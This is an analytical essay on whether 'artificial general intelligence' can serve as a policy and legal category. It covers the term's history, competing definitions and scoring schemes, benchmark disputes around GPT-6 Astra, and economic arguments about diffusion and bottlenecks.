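# Is "AGI" a useful category for policy? General capability, adoption by sector, and what rules should target

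## What AGI means and what the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, such as writing software, analysing a contract or diagnosing an illness. This is close to the common definition given in *AGI*, a briefing by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, but definitions vary, sometimes widely. Several AI companies have made AGI their stated goal, forecasters predict when it will arrive, and the United States Congress has used the term in a defence law. People also disagree about whether AGI already exists. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, noted in 2026 that serious people had declared it achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 (more declarations followed in September), while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

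Researchers disagree about whether AGI is a useful category for policy. Some think it misleads governments, because a technology's effects depend on how people and sectors adopt it. Others think general capability creates problems of its own, some of which governments have to deal with before the systems are widely adopted.

### Origin of the term

The researcher Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and could be used in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

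The present usage comes from a book title. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin were preparing a volume on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He dates the book to 2005, while IBM gives 2007. He had also considered "strong AI", the inventor Ray Kurzweil's phrase, but decided against it because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insult to systems like the chess computer Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

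AGI came to be contrasted with "narrow" AI, meaning a system that does one thing, such as playing chess, filtering spam or spotting credit card fraud. In the MIRI interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel conceded that narrow AI "is also real AI in its own sense". In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the term AGI appealed to researchers who felt their field had shrunk to single tasks and wanted to return to its original aim. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that sorted her colleagues into those doing meaningful work and everyone else. On either account, AGI named a direction for research, and nobody yet needed to know exactly where the threshold lay.

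### From a company's mission to a defence law

When it launched, OpenAI (2015) gave its goal as advancing "digital intelligence" and did not use the term AGI. The programmer Simon Willison, who compared the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings, found the same phrase in the filing for 2016. In April 2018, the OpenAI Charter made AGI the company's mission and defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition measured AGI by paid work, whereas Goertzel and his friends had thought about the breadth of a system's mental abilities.

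The charter also made AGI the trigger for a commitment. OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical condition would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The exact meaning of AGI now mattered, since someone would have to judge when a rival had come close. Even OpenAI did not yet use the term consistently. In the same month, Jack Clark (2018), then its strategy and communications director, described the company's goal to a committee of Congress in terms of "powerful artificial intelligence". When OpenAI later set up a new legal structure, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever used nearly the charter's definition in *The OpenAI Mission* to explain why the company needed more capital.

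OpenAI has since come to use the term less. Its 2018 charter contains "AGI" twelve times, while *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, contains it twice. The mission is still that AGI should benefit all of humanity, but Altman now writes of society contending with "each successive level of AI capability", which implies that no one level is special. The promise to assist a rival is also gone, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. The change should not be overstated, however, because OpenAI had already predicted in the charter that AI would have broad effects on society before AGI.

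Governments began using the term "AGI" while keeping an older approach to AI. In September 2021 the British government said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI, meaning AGI whose goals diverge from those of people, but it left the regulation of AI to each sector's regulators. The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) defended this approach on the grounds that the details always have to be settled use by use and that existing regulators can react faster than a new regime. It also admitted that the approach could produce contradictory demands and leave some problems that no regulator covers.

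In the United States, AGI became an object of national rivalry. The top recommendation of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI companies and a high-priority defence rating for the supplies they need. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. It defines AGI, in a single sentence, as systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. A programme could meet the first standard without coming near the second. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, said in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the commission chose this goal because everyone seemed to be heading for AGI and the United States had to move first.

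S. 2604, a Senate bill of July 2025, would have had the Secretary of Defense set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" by April 1, 2026. Section 1535 of the FY2026 NDAA (the annual defence act), which Congress enacted that December, has the same deadline but calls the body the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee". The committee must still prepare a policy for systems that "approach or achieve" AGI and assess whether adversaries are pursuing it. The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. This may do little harm for a committee that plans and writes reports, but a company facing a fine would have more reason to object to an undefined term.

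### Capability and use: the example of a hospital

Much of the dispute is about the difference between what a system can do and what happens once people have it. Suppose a hospital buys an AI model that reads chest scans. On stored images, the model finds tumours as reliably as the hospital's own radiologists. This is the model's capability, meaning what it can do in a test or under favourable conditions. Adoption is the hospital's decision to use the model in its work.

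Whether the purchase helps depends on fit with practice, meaning how well a product matches the customer's existing workflow, data, skills, liability and rules. The hospital's scanners may be older than those that produced the test images. The law may require a doctor to sign every report, and the insurer may want to know who is liable for a missed tumour. To benefit from the model, the hospital needs complementary innovations, meaning the products, training, reorganisation and rules that a technology requires to be worthwhile. These might include a viewer that lets radiologists check the model's findings quickly, a new rota, and a settled rule on liability.

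Even then, the gain may be small. If a patient waits 20 days from referral to treatment (8 for a scan, 2 for the report and 10 for a biopsy and a surgeon), making the report instant with the model cuts the wait to 18 days. Further improvement in reading scans can't shorten it, because the bottlenecks (the slow steps that limit the gain from speeding up the others) are the waits for the scan, the biopsy and the surgeon.

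Diffusion is the spread of adoption and effective use across firms, sectors and countries over time. Effective use matters because a hospital that buys a model and leaves it idle raises the adoption figures without improving anyone's health. Economists call a technology "general-purpose" when many sectors use it and each has to make further inventions before it pays off. Electricity is the standard example. Clifford Chance's *UK aims to become a global AI superpower* (2021) quotes a looser definition from the British strategy, which covers technologies with many possible applications that "can transform the whole economy". Although the term resembles "artificial general intelligence", a general-purpose technology need not be intelligent, let alone match a human mind.

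So far the hospital has been in control. But suppose the scan reader is one application of a general model that is also good at finding flaws in software. A criminal can then use the model to break into the hospital's records. The criminal needs no procurement process or liability rule, and the hospital is harmed by a capability it never adopted. METR lists cyber attacks and help with biological weapons among the severe risks of AGI, and notes that systems short of AGI could pose them to a lesser degree. Attackers also face bottlenecks. METR reports that in influence campaigns, getting content in front of people may be harder than producing it.

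### Three claims and who holds them

Critics and defenders of AGI as a policy category often talk past each other, because they run three separate claims together.

The vagueness claim is that AGI is too ill-defined to use. Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. From a distance the fuzziness did no damage, since everyone could see roughly where the speaker was pointing. Today's systems are inside the cloud: they satisfy some definitions and fall well short of others. The reason is jaggedness, the uneven profile of AI systems, which exceed people at some tasks and fail at others that look easier. Had AI improved evenly, the various definitions might all have come true at about the same time. The computer scientist Pei Wang draws the legal consequence in Scientific American: a regulation that fits every definition of AGI is "simply impossible". (This leaves open whether a regulation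 could pick one definition and stick to it.)

A related complaint is about how people use the term, so a sharper definition would not answer it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *AI's False Gods* (2025) that talk of imminent AGI helps companies raise money and lends the technology a "veneer of inevitability". According to a summary of the full report, *Artificial Power* (2025), such talk also obscures structural harms and market concentration. After reviewing some 75 years of definitions, the writer Jasmine Sun reaches a milder conclusion in *agi (disambiguation)*, that AGI works better as the name of a shared outlook than as a technical milestone.

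The diffusion claim is that even a well-defined AGI would not mark when its effects occur. Its best-known advocates, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made the case in 2025 in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AGI with the atomic bomb, the model for the American commission's proposal. The bomb was a sensible milestone because the explosion was obvious and the consequences were immediate, and they expect neither to be true of AGI. Economic effects have to wait for products, training, reorganisation and law, which took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. They therefore consider a company's announcement that it has built AGI "not an actionable event".

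Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also an objection to OpenAI's definition. Whether an AI system outperforms a medical researcher depends in part on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They say society should not and will not allow this, so the system cannot do the researcher's job however capable it is. They generalise this by distinguishing capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which people grant or withhold. An AI system in a hospital might be capable of recognising that a patient needs a biopsy but lack the power to order one without a doctor. They also say work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding shows that how well a country puts inventions to productive use matters more economically than where the inventions came from.

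The capability claim is that policy must respond to general capability, whatever anyone calls it. In *The Three AI Pills*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what future systems will be able to do. In his view, anyone who expects AI to do much more than it does now already has enough reason to support more safety testing (including of models that companies use only internally), auditing, transparency and liability rules. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, stresses AI R&D automation, which means using AI to do the research that produces better AI. In its scenario, the decisive changes begin inside an AI company, well before ordinary adoption by the rest of the economy.

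Toner accepts both the vagueness claim and the capability claim. She wants to retire the word "AGI" because she takes extremely advanced AI seriously and thinks confusion over the word is making it harder for people to prepare for it. She would instead name specific milestones, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips, and explain why each would change things. A legislature could follow her advice by deleting "AGI" from every bill and still require companies to report when their systems take over the companies' AI research.

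The diffusion claim and the capability claim are harder to reconcile, but they conflict less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, and they want early warning systems for it. They say AGI definitions do not capture this risk, since AGI and recursive self-improvement could each arrive without the other. The two sides still disagree about how many of the important effects bypass ordinary adoption, as the break-in at the hospital does, and how long people will go on withholding power from capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect business incentives, backed by regulation where necessary, to favour oversight. Mowshowitz expects that, once AI is sufficiently advanced, those who rely on it more will outcompete those who rely on it less. If he is right, competition will make it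 harder to keep a doctor in charge of the biopsy.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

Testing the claim that "AGI" is vague requires analyzing definitions and legal texts, and productivity data cannot help. The claim fails for any definition that two inspectors would apply in the same way to the same system.

Economic theory, histories of earlier technologies, workplace experiments and usage records all bear on the diffusion claim, because they can show how long a capability takes to have an effect and which bottlenecks delay it. Test scores cannot show this, just as one could learn nothing about the patient's 20 days from the model's accuracy on stored scans. The histories are an imperfect guide to AI, because no earlier technology could do any of the work of adapting itself to its users.

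The relevant evidence for the capability claim comes from capability tests and incidents. A documented attack by an AI system that no customer had deployed would strongly support the claim, while a survey showing that most firms gain little from AI would hardly weaken it. Forecasts matter to both sides because a danger 30 years away calls for different measures from one three years away. But a forecast of "AGI" is unclear unless it defines the term clearly, and two forecasters who give the same year may expect different machines.

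## Can AGI be defined well enough to carry a rule?

If a law required companies to notify the government before releasing an AGI, "AGI" would be the law's trigger, the condition that brings a duty into force. Two inspectors examining the same model would have to agree, before its release, on whether it is an AGI. The definition would also have to relate to the law's purpose, because a trigger can be easy to apply and still be irrelevant to it.

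Short definitions tend to fail because they leave too much open. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unspecified, namely which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions. The choice of humans alone can change whether a system qualifies. Most adults cannot program, so a model that writes better code than the average adult may still write worse code than every professional. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, find that the definitions Microsoft, OpenAI and Google use also leave open which humans to compare against.

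### Impact, internals and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three kinds, based on a system's impact on the world, its internals, or its behaviour in controlled tests. They think every kind is either too strict or too weak.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its impact, as systems that outperform people at most paid work. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such systems would matter enormously, but object that the definition describes the state of the world rather than a property of the system. Whether AI outperforms people at most work depends at least as much on how organisations change and what people allow AI to do as on the AI itself, so they regard testing for it in a laboratory as a category error. Nobody can build a convincing imitation of every workplace, so people would find out whether a system met the definition only after it had spread through the economy.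 The mix of paid work also changes as workers shift to tasks that machines have not yet taken over.

The inspectors would thus arrive years too late to enforce a duty to notify before release. Impact definitions can still suit other purposes. If a government wanted to extend unemployment insurance once AI had displaced a certain share of workers, an impact definition would be the right trigger. Laboratory tests also provide some evidence of how AI would perform at work. Employers hire people based on tests and trial tasks, which only forecast performance, and a forecast may be enough to justify some precautions.

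Some impact definitions are easier to check. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed to define AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. An accountant could nearly apply this definition, although Fletcher and Khan ask how anyone would decide that the AI itself had generated the money. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *A Definition of AGI*, which is that the iPhone also generates billions but is not generally intelligent.

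Some definitions of AGI are based on a system's internals, meaning whether it understands cause and effect, plans, and learns new skills the way people do. Researchers cannot easily observe any of this inside a model, so they test its behaviour instead. The best-known example is the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, it always turns out that engineers can build systems that pass such tests without the humanlike internals the testers were looking for. They also expect AI to transform society long before it resembles a human mind in every respect, so a law triggered by that resemblance would not yet apply when people needed it.

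Definitions based on behaviour in tests are the most common kind, and the only kind an inspector could apply before a release. Metaculus, a forecasting website, defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such definitions encourage developers to build systems that beat the exam without necessarily being useful. A legal threshold would also create the opposite incentive, since a company could avoid the duty by configuring its model to fall just short.

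### How jaggedness separates the definitions

The choice of definition matters because AI systems have developed unevenly. Toner thinks that if progress had been smooth, a system might have met all the definitions at about the same time. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, they gave it full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. Someone who defined AGI by mathematics of that standard could have declared it achieved in 2025, while someone who required the ability to retain new experience would have seen no progress since GPT-4, two years earlier.

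Toner thinks the term "AGI" stopped being useful as early as 2022. ChatGPT was then below human level in most ways, but it was "general" in a way that earlier AI had not been, and people coined the confusingly similar term "general-purpose artificial intelligence" for it. She writes that three people can now use the word AGI and believe they agree, though one means a 2025 chatbot with access to tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain. In 2005 all three would have had the same broad direction in mind. If a legislature used the word in a law now, each of them would think it applied to a different set of companies.

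She recommends "superintelligence" for anyone who wants a single word for AI far beyond today's, though she admits it is just as fuzzy as "AGI". She thinks it works because today's systems are still far from it. Her advice suits conversation better than legislation, because a law has to work when systems get close, and by then "superintelligence" may have the same problem "AGI" has now.

### Six traps, and who benefits from them

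Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, go further than Toner and argue that the pursuit of AGI harms the field's choice of goals. They describe six traps:

- **Illusion of consensus:** people share a term and overlook that they want different things.
- **Supercharging bad science:** a vague concept makes claims hard to refute, and nobody can tell whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.
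- **Presuming value-neutrality:** researchers present a choice as purely technical when it is partly political, such as which abilities deserve to count as intelligence.
- **Goal lottery:** incentives or luck decide which goals a field adopts. The race for top benchmark scores is one example.
- **Generality debt:** developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight different things that researchers mean by "generality".
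- **Normalized exclusion:** the people and disciplines whose work AGI would supposedly take over have little say in the goal.

These are objections to AGI as a research goal, and legislators are not choosing a research goal. But the illusion of consensus is also a danger in a parliament, where a bill may pass because each member imagines a different machine. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the reply that researchers should just define AGI better, and admit they cannot rule out a definition that avoids the traps. They reject the reply mainly because they want many specific goals instead of a single one, and because the words "general" and "intelligence" invite hype however carefully they are defined. The objection about hype would apply to a legal term too. If a regulator found that a model met the statutory threshold, the public would take it as news that AGI had arrived.

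Other critics think the vagueness persists because it is useful. The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a milestone so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other aim. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate impact of data centres because he thought AGI had the best chance of solving climate change. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that definitions of AGI mostly serve the financial interests of the organisations trying to build it, and that the term helps executives avoid accountability while they collect private and public money. They believe that promises of AGI helped motivate the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives passed in 2025.

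The charge is plausible, but a motive does not make a definition wrong. Aguilera Briones argues that a criterion from a company that profits from the verdict may be sound, but is not independent enough to serve as a public standard without outside checks. He wants anyone who adopts a definition to ask who wrote it, who certifies that a system meets it, and who may revise it. If a government needs a definition, the charge is therefore a good reason for it to write its own.

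### Levels and scores

The best-known attempt to define AGI precisely is "Levels of AGI", a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris and colleagues. It replaced the single threshold with a series of levels based on what systems can do, regardless of how they do it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes the scheme's upper levels. A "Competent" system performs most tasks at the 50th percentile of adults skilled at them. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" requires the 99th, and "Superhuman" requires outperforming all humans. Below these are "Emerging" AGI, where the scheme placed the systems of about 2024, and level 0, for no AI.

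A second scale separates narrow systems from general ones. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, counts as a virtuoso but narrow system. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) gives a version of the scheme in which a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

The Levels would appeal to a regulator, who could attach light duties to one level and heavy duties to the next. They also specify which humans to compare a system with. But to apply them, an inspector would need a list of tasks, a sample of skilled adults for each, and a decision on how many tasks make "most". One inspector might accept 60 tasks out of 100, while another might require 90. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the Levels for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five degrees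 of it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the Levels, concedes that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare systems robustly with people, and that these gaps make effective policy harder to write.

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to supply the missing list. They define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. For the abilities that make up such an adult they turned to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists drew up by working out statistically which test results tend to go together. Its broad abilities gave them ten domains, each worth 10% of an "AGI score", and 100% means AGI. They scored two models:

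| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

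Many of the tasks are easy for people. The memory storage tasks include recalling an address that someone mentioned earlier in the day. The reasoning tasks include a card-sorting test in which the subject must infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". The framework leaves out physical skills, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that it does not directly predict automation or economic effects.

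Most criticism has concerned the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing from one session to the next can be generally intelligent, although equal weights take only 10 points off its total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the plain average because it lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. With a geometric mean (multiply the ten domain scores and take the tenth root), the zero for memory storage would reduce GPT-5's total from 57% to 0%. With a plain average but double weight for memory storage, the total would be about 51%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable and that the total can mislead, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

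The dispute over weights doesn't matter if the threshold is 100%, because a system must earn full marks everywhere to reach it under any weighting. But that threshold is extremely strict. One of the speed tasks is to draw as many circles as possible with a computer mouse in 20 seconds. A system that equalled an educated adult in everything except moving the pointer would score 99% and fall outside a law about AGI. If the legislature lowered the threshold to 80% to prevent this, the weights would matter again.

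Grading is another difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and let evaluators use the best tests available, so the definition doesn't go out of date with any one test. But they expect different people to arrive at different scores, so two inspectors could disagree. A law could appoint a single grader and fix the questions, but that would make it easier for companies to train their models on those questions.

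*A Definition of AGI* also lists several strategically important kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, AI that can carry out complex cyber campaigns against infrastructure, and AI that can do all of AI research by itself. A safety rule triggered by AGI might therefore take effect too late, even if the test for AGI were perfect. A government worried about pathogens would do better to test AI systems for the ability to engineer them.

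### GPT-6 Astra under five definitions

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". But Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans* that, under questioning, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, although he personally thought it did. The published results answer that question more clearly under some definitions of AGI than under others.

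ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill people can, just as efficiently. ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's current test, puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of the games. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and manages what it can remember. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

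The harness affected Astra's score more than the model's reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with reasoning effort set to "none" still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. A law that defined AGI as scoring 90% on ARC-AGI-3 without specifying the harness would therefore have classified Astra as AGI in the adapter but not in the Standard harness.

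There are reasonable arguments for either choice. OpenAI argues that its settings better reflect how people use the model, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that they greatly improved the results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. Comparing scores across the two setups is misleading. TNW admits that its launch coverage did this when it compared Astra's 99.9% from the adapter with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness.

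ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. In the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, so on these games it has met the requirement for human efficiency. The results don't establish that it meets the requirement for "any skill", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life does not. ARC Prize had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

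Astra has not been shown to meet OpenAI's charter definition of AGI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of complex professional tasks in real software, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they hardly suggest a system that outperforms people at most paid work. They don't rule it out either, because OpenAI gives no human scores for comparison and people might also fail many of the tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that no such table could settle the question. The same table shows that Astra's abilities are uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.2% on the broad academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

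Astra's level under the Levels of AGI framework is uncertain, because neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize reports Astra's results as percentiles of skilled adults across most non-physical tasks. Astra is surely at least "Emerging", and its performance in mathematics would fit a much higher level, but mathematics alone cannot qualify it as "Competent" in general.

Astra probably doesn't count as AGI under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, because of its memory. OpenAI describes an experimental feature in Codex, its programming tool, that lets Astra keep notes during long jobs and search earlier parts of the work. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and external search as "capability contortions", workarounds that hide the lack of a real long-term memory. A grader who took the same view of Astra's notes might give it no marks for memory storage, which would limit its score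 to 90% even with full marks in the other nine domains. A more generous grader would give it some credit, but Astra would still need full marks in every domain to qualify.

The clearest claim that AGI already exists came seven months before Astra's release, in a *Nature* comment by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* It argues that if we compare fairly and avoid bias in favour of humans, some artificial systems are already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). If earlier models met those standards, Astra does too. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence, because benchmarks measure specific capabilities under controlled conditions. Someone who defines AGI by how a system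 works internally would object that people and language models can give the same answers for very different reasons.

Everyone in this dispute can accept Astra's scores. Aguilera Briones found the same pattern when he used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform an educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on psychological profiles or efficient learning did not, and economic definitions were inconclusive without data on whether AI was replacing labour. He did all the scoring himself, and others have yet to check this demonstration, but Astra's results divide in much the same way.

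### Whether the law can live with a vague term

One can reply that many laws work despite their vague terms. Courts decide whether a surgeon took "reasonable care" without a numerical definition of care. Toner grants that justice and freedom are useful concepts even though they are fuzzy. Privacy laws remain in force despite disagreement about what privacy means. According to research cited by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, that disagreement is even desirable, because it lets the concept adapt to new technology.

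This is a good defence of some uses of "AGI", such as the Pentagon steering committee's mandate to plan for it. Vagueness causes more trouble in a rule with penalties. "Reasonable care" works in such a rule because courts have heard many negligence cases and everyone agrees about the clear ones, such as the surgeon who operates drunk. Courts have heard no AGI cases, and serious people disagree even about Astra. A duty to notify before release also requires the company to know beforehand whether it has built an AGI, whereas a court can judge the surgeon after the operation.

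"AGI" is ambiguous as well as vague. "Reasonable care" is a single vague standard, whereas "AGI" can refer to task performance, a psychological profile or learning efficiency. Aguilera Briones calls these three different quantities, and evidence about one of them cannot show that it is the right one to use. If prosecutors accused a company of failing to report an AGI, they could cite the comment in *Nature*, and the company could cite ARC Prize. The judge would have to choose between definitions, which is a decision for the legislature.

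The legislature can make that decision by naming a test, a harness, a passing score and an agency that certifies the result and updates the test as models improve. Two inspectors could then agree within a week on whether Astra qualifies. But the score alone would determine which systems the law covers, and the law would work the same way without mentioning AGI. Its supporters would still have to show that systems above the passing score cause the problem the law is meant to solve, and that systems below it do not.

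## Economic theory: how capability becomes economic effect

A rule that covers every AI system above some test score makes economic sense only if systems above that score change wages, prices or output. Economists disagree about how quickly a capability has these effects. Those who expect slow effects and those who expect explosive growth often use the same equations, but they get different answers because they assume different things about which tasks will still need people.

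### The diffusion argument, stage by stage

Narayanan and Kapoor gave the case for slow effects in an essay of April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they do not mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They separate four things that people tend to run together: the invention of a method (such as the large language model), its development into products, adoption, and diffusion. Each stage has its own speed limits, and they expect the whole process to take decades. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same argument, gives an example and a measure of progress for each stage:

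| Stage | Example | Measure of progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Experiments on how much users gain | The gap between capability and reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals building simple apps | Surveys | The time people need to learn, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Reorganisation, laws and norms |

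Test scores understate the gap between methods and products. Narayanan points out that AI can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's job is not to answer bar exam questions. Reliability is a separate problem. A model that drafts nine out of ten contracts correctly does well on a test, but a law firm still has to check all ten to find the faulty one.

Slow adoption also slows the development of better products, in Narayanan's view. He thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which it can do only where people already use it. His example is the self-driving car, which took decades to develop.

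If a company builds a system that passes an agreed test for AGI, only the first of the table's four rows changes. The hospital still needs its complementary innovations, and arranging them will take about as long as before. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor expect no economic shock at the threshold. Their later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that many of the limits on AI lie outside the system. An AI could not remove those limits by redesigning itself.

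Narayanan and Kapoor describe this causal chain as a very weak claim, which many readers find almost tautological. It is hard to deny that benefits come from use, but the chain alone does not imply that they will take decades to arrive. Someone could accept every stage and still expect each to take months. The estimate of decades rests on precedents such as electricity and computing, and on the assumption that AI will not itself speed up the later stages. They also limit the claim in time. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's and say they do not know what comes after it.

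### Why general-purpose technologies pay off late

In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg pointed out that general-purpose technologies keep improving and make further invention more worthwhile in the sectors that use them. The makers and users of such a technology therefore depend on each other's investment, which causes the delay. A maker of electric motors earns more if factories redesign themselves around motors, and a factory gains more from a redesign if motors keep improving. Neither gets the full benefit of its own investment, because part of that benefit goes to the other, so both invest less and later than would be best for the economy as a whole.

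Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed the productivity J-curve to explain why measured productivity can fall before it rises when firms adopt a new technology. If a firm with 100 workers assigns 5 of them to redesign its work around AI, and output falls by 5%, measured productivity also falls by 5%. The new way of working is a valuable asset, but the statistics mostly record the lost output and not the asset. When the redesign raises output some years later, the statistics overstate the improvement because they left out the investment that produced it. Weak productivity figures are therefore equally compatible with a technology that will soon raise productivity and one that never will.

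Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find a similar pattern for a different reason. They model work as a sequence of necessary steps, in which AI can carry out several adjacent steps as a "chain". If three steps of a five-step job suit AI and are next to each other, a person can hand over the work once and take it back once. If they are the first, third and fifth steps, the person has to do this three times, which may take more effort than the AI saves. The gain therefore depends on where the suitable steps are as well as how many there are.

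Their model also implies that a firm may benefit from giving AI a step that a person does better, if that step joins two chains of AI steps. Improvements in AI can therefore bring little gain until they let a firm join its chains, and then a large one. Their evidence fits the model, since AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring steps. On this account, the diffusion argument is right that test scores predict gains poorly, but the gains can be larger than the scores suggest as well as smaller.

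### The bottleneck formula

A simple formula captures the core of the argument. Suppose a job takes 1 unit of time, and a share *s* of it consists of work that AI can speed up *k* times. The rest, 1 − *s*, takes as long as before, while the share *s* now takes *s*/*k*. The new total is (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*, so the job as a whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes 80% of a job ten times faster, the job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its original time, which makes it about 3.6 times faster. If AI makes that 80% instantaneous, the other 20% still takes as long as before, so the speed-up can never exceed 5. In the hospital, the report takes up a tenth of the patient's wait, so even an AI that read scans instantly would speed up the whole process by a factor of only 1.11.

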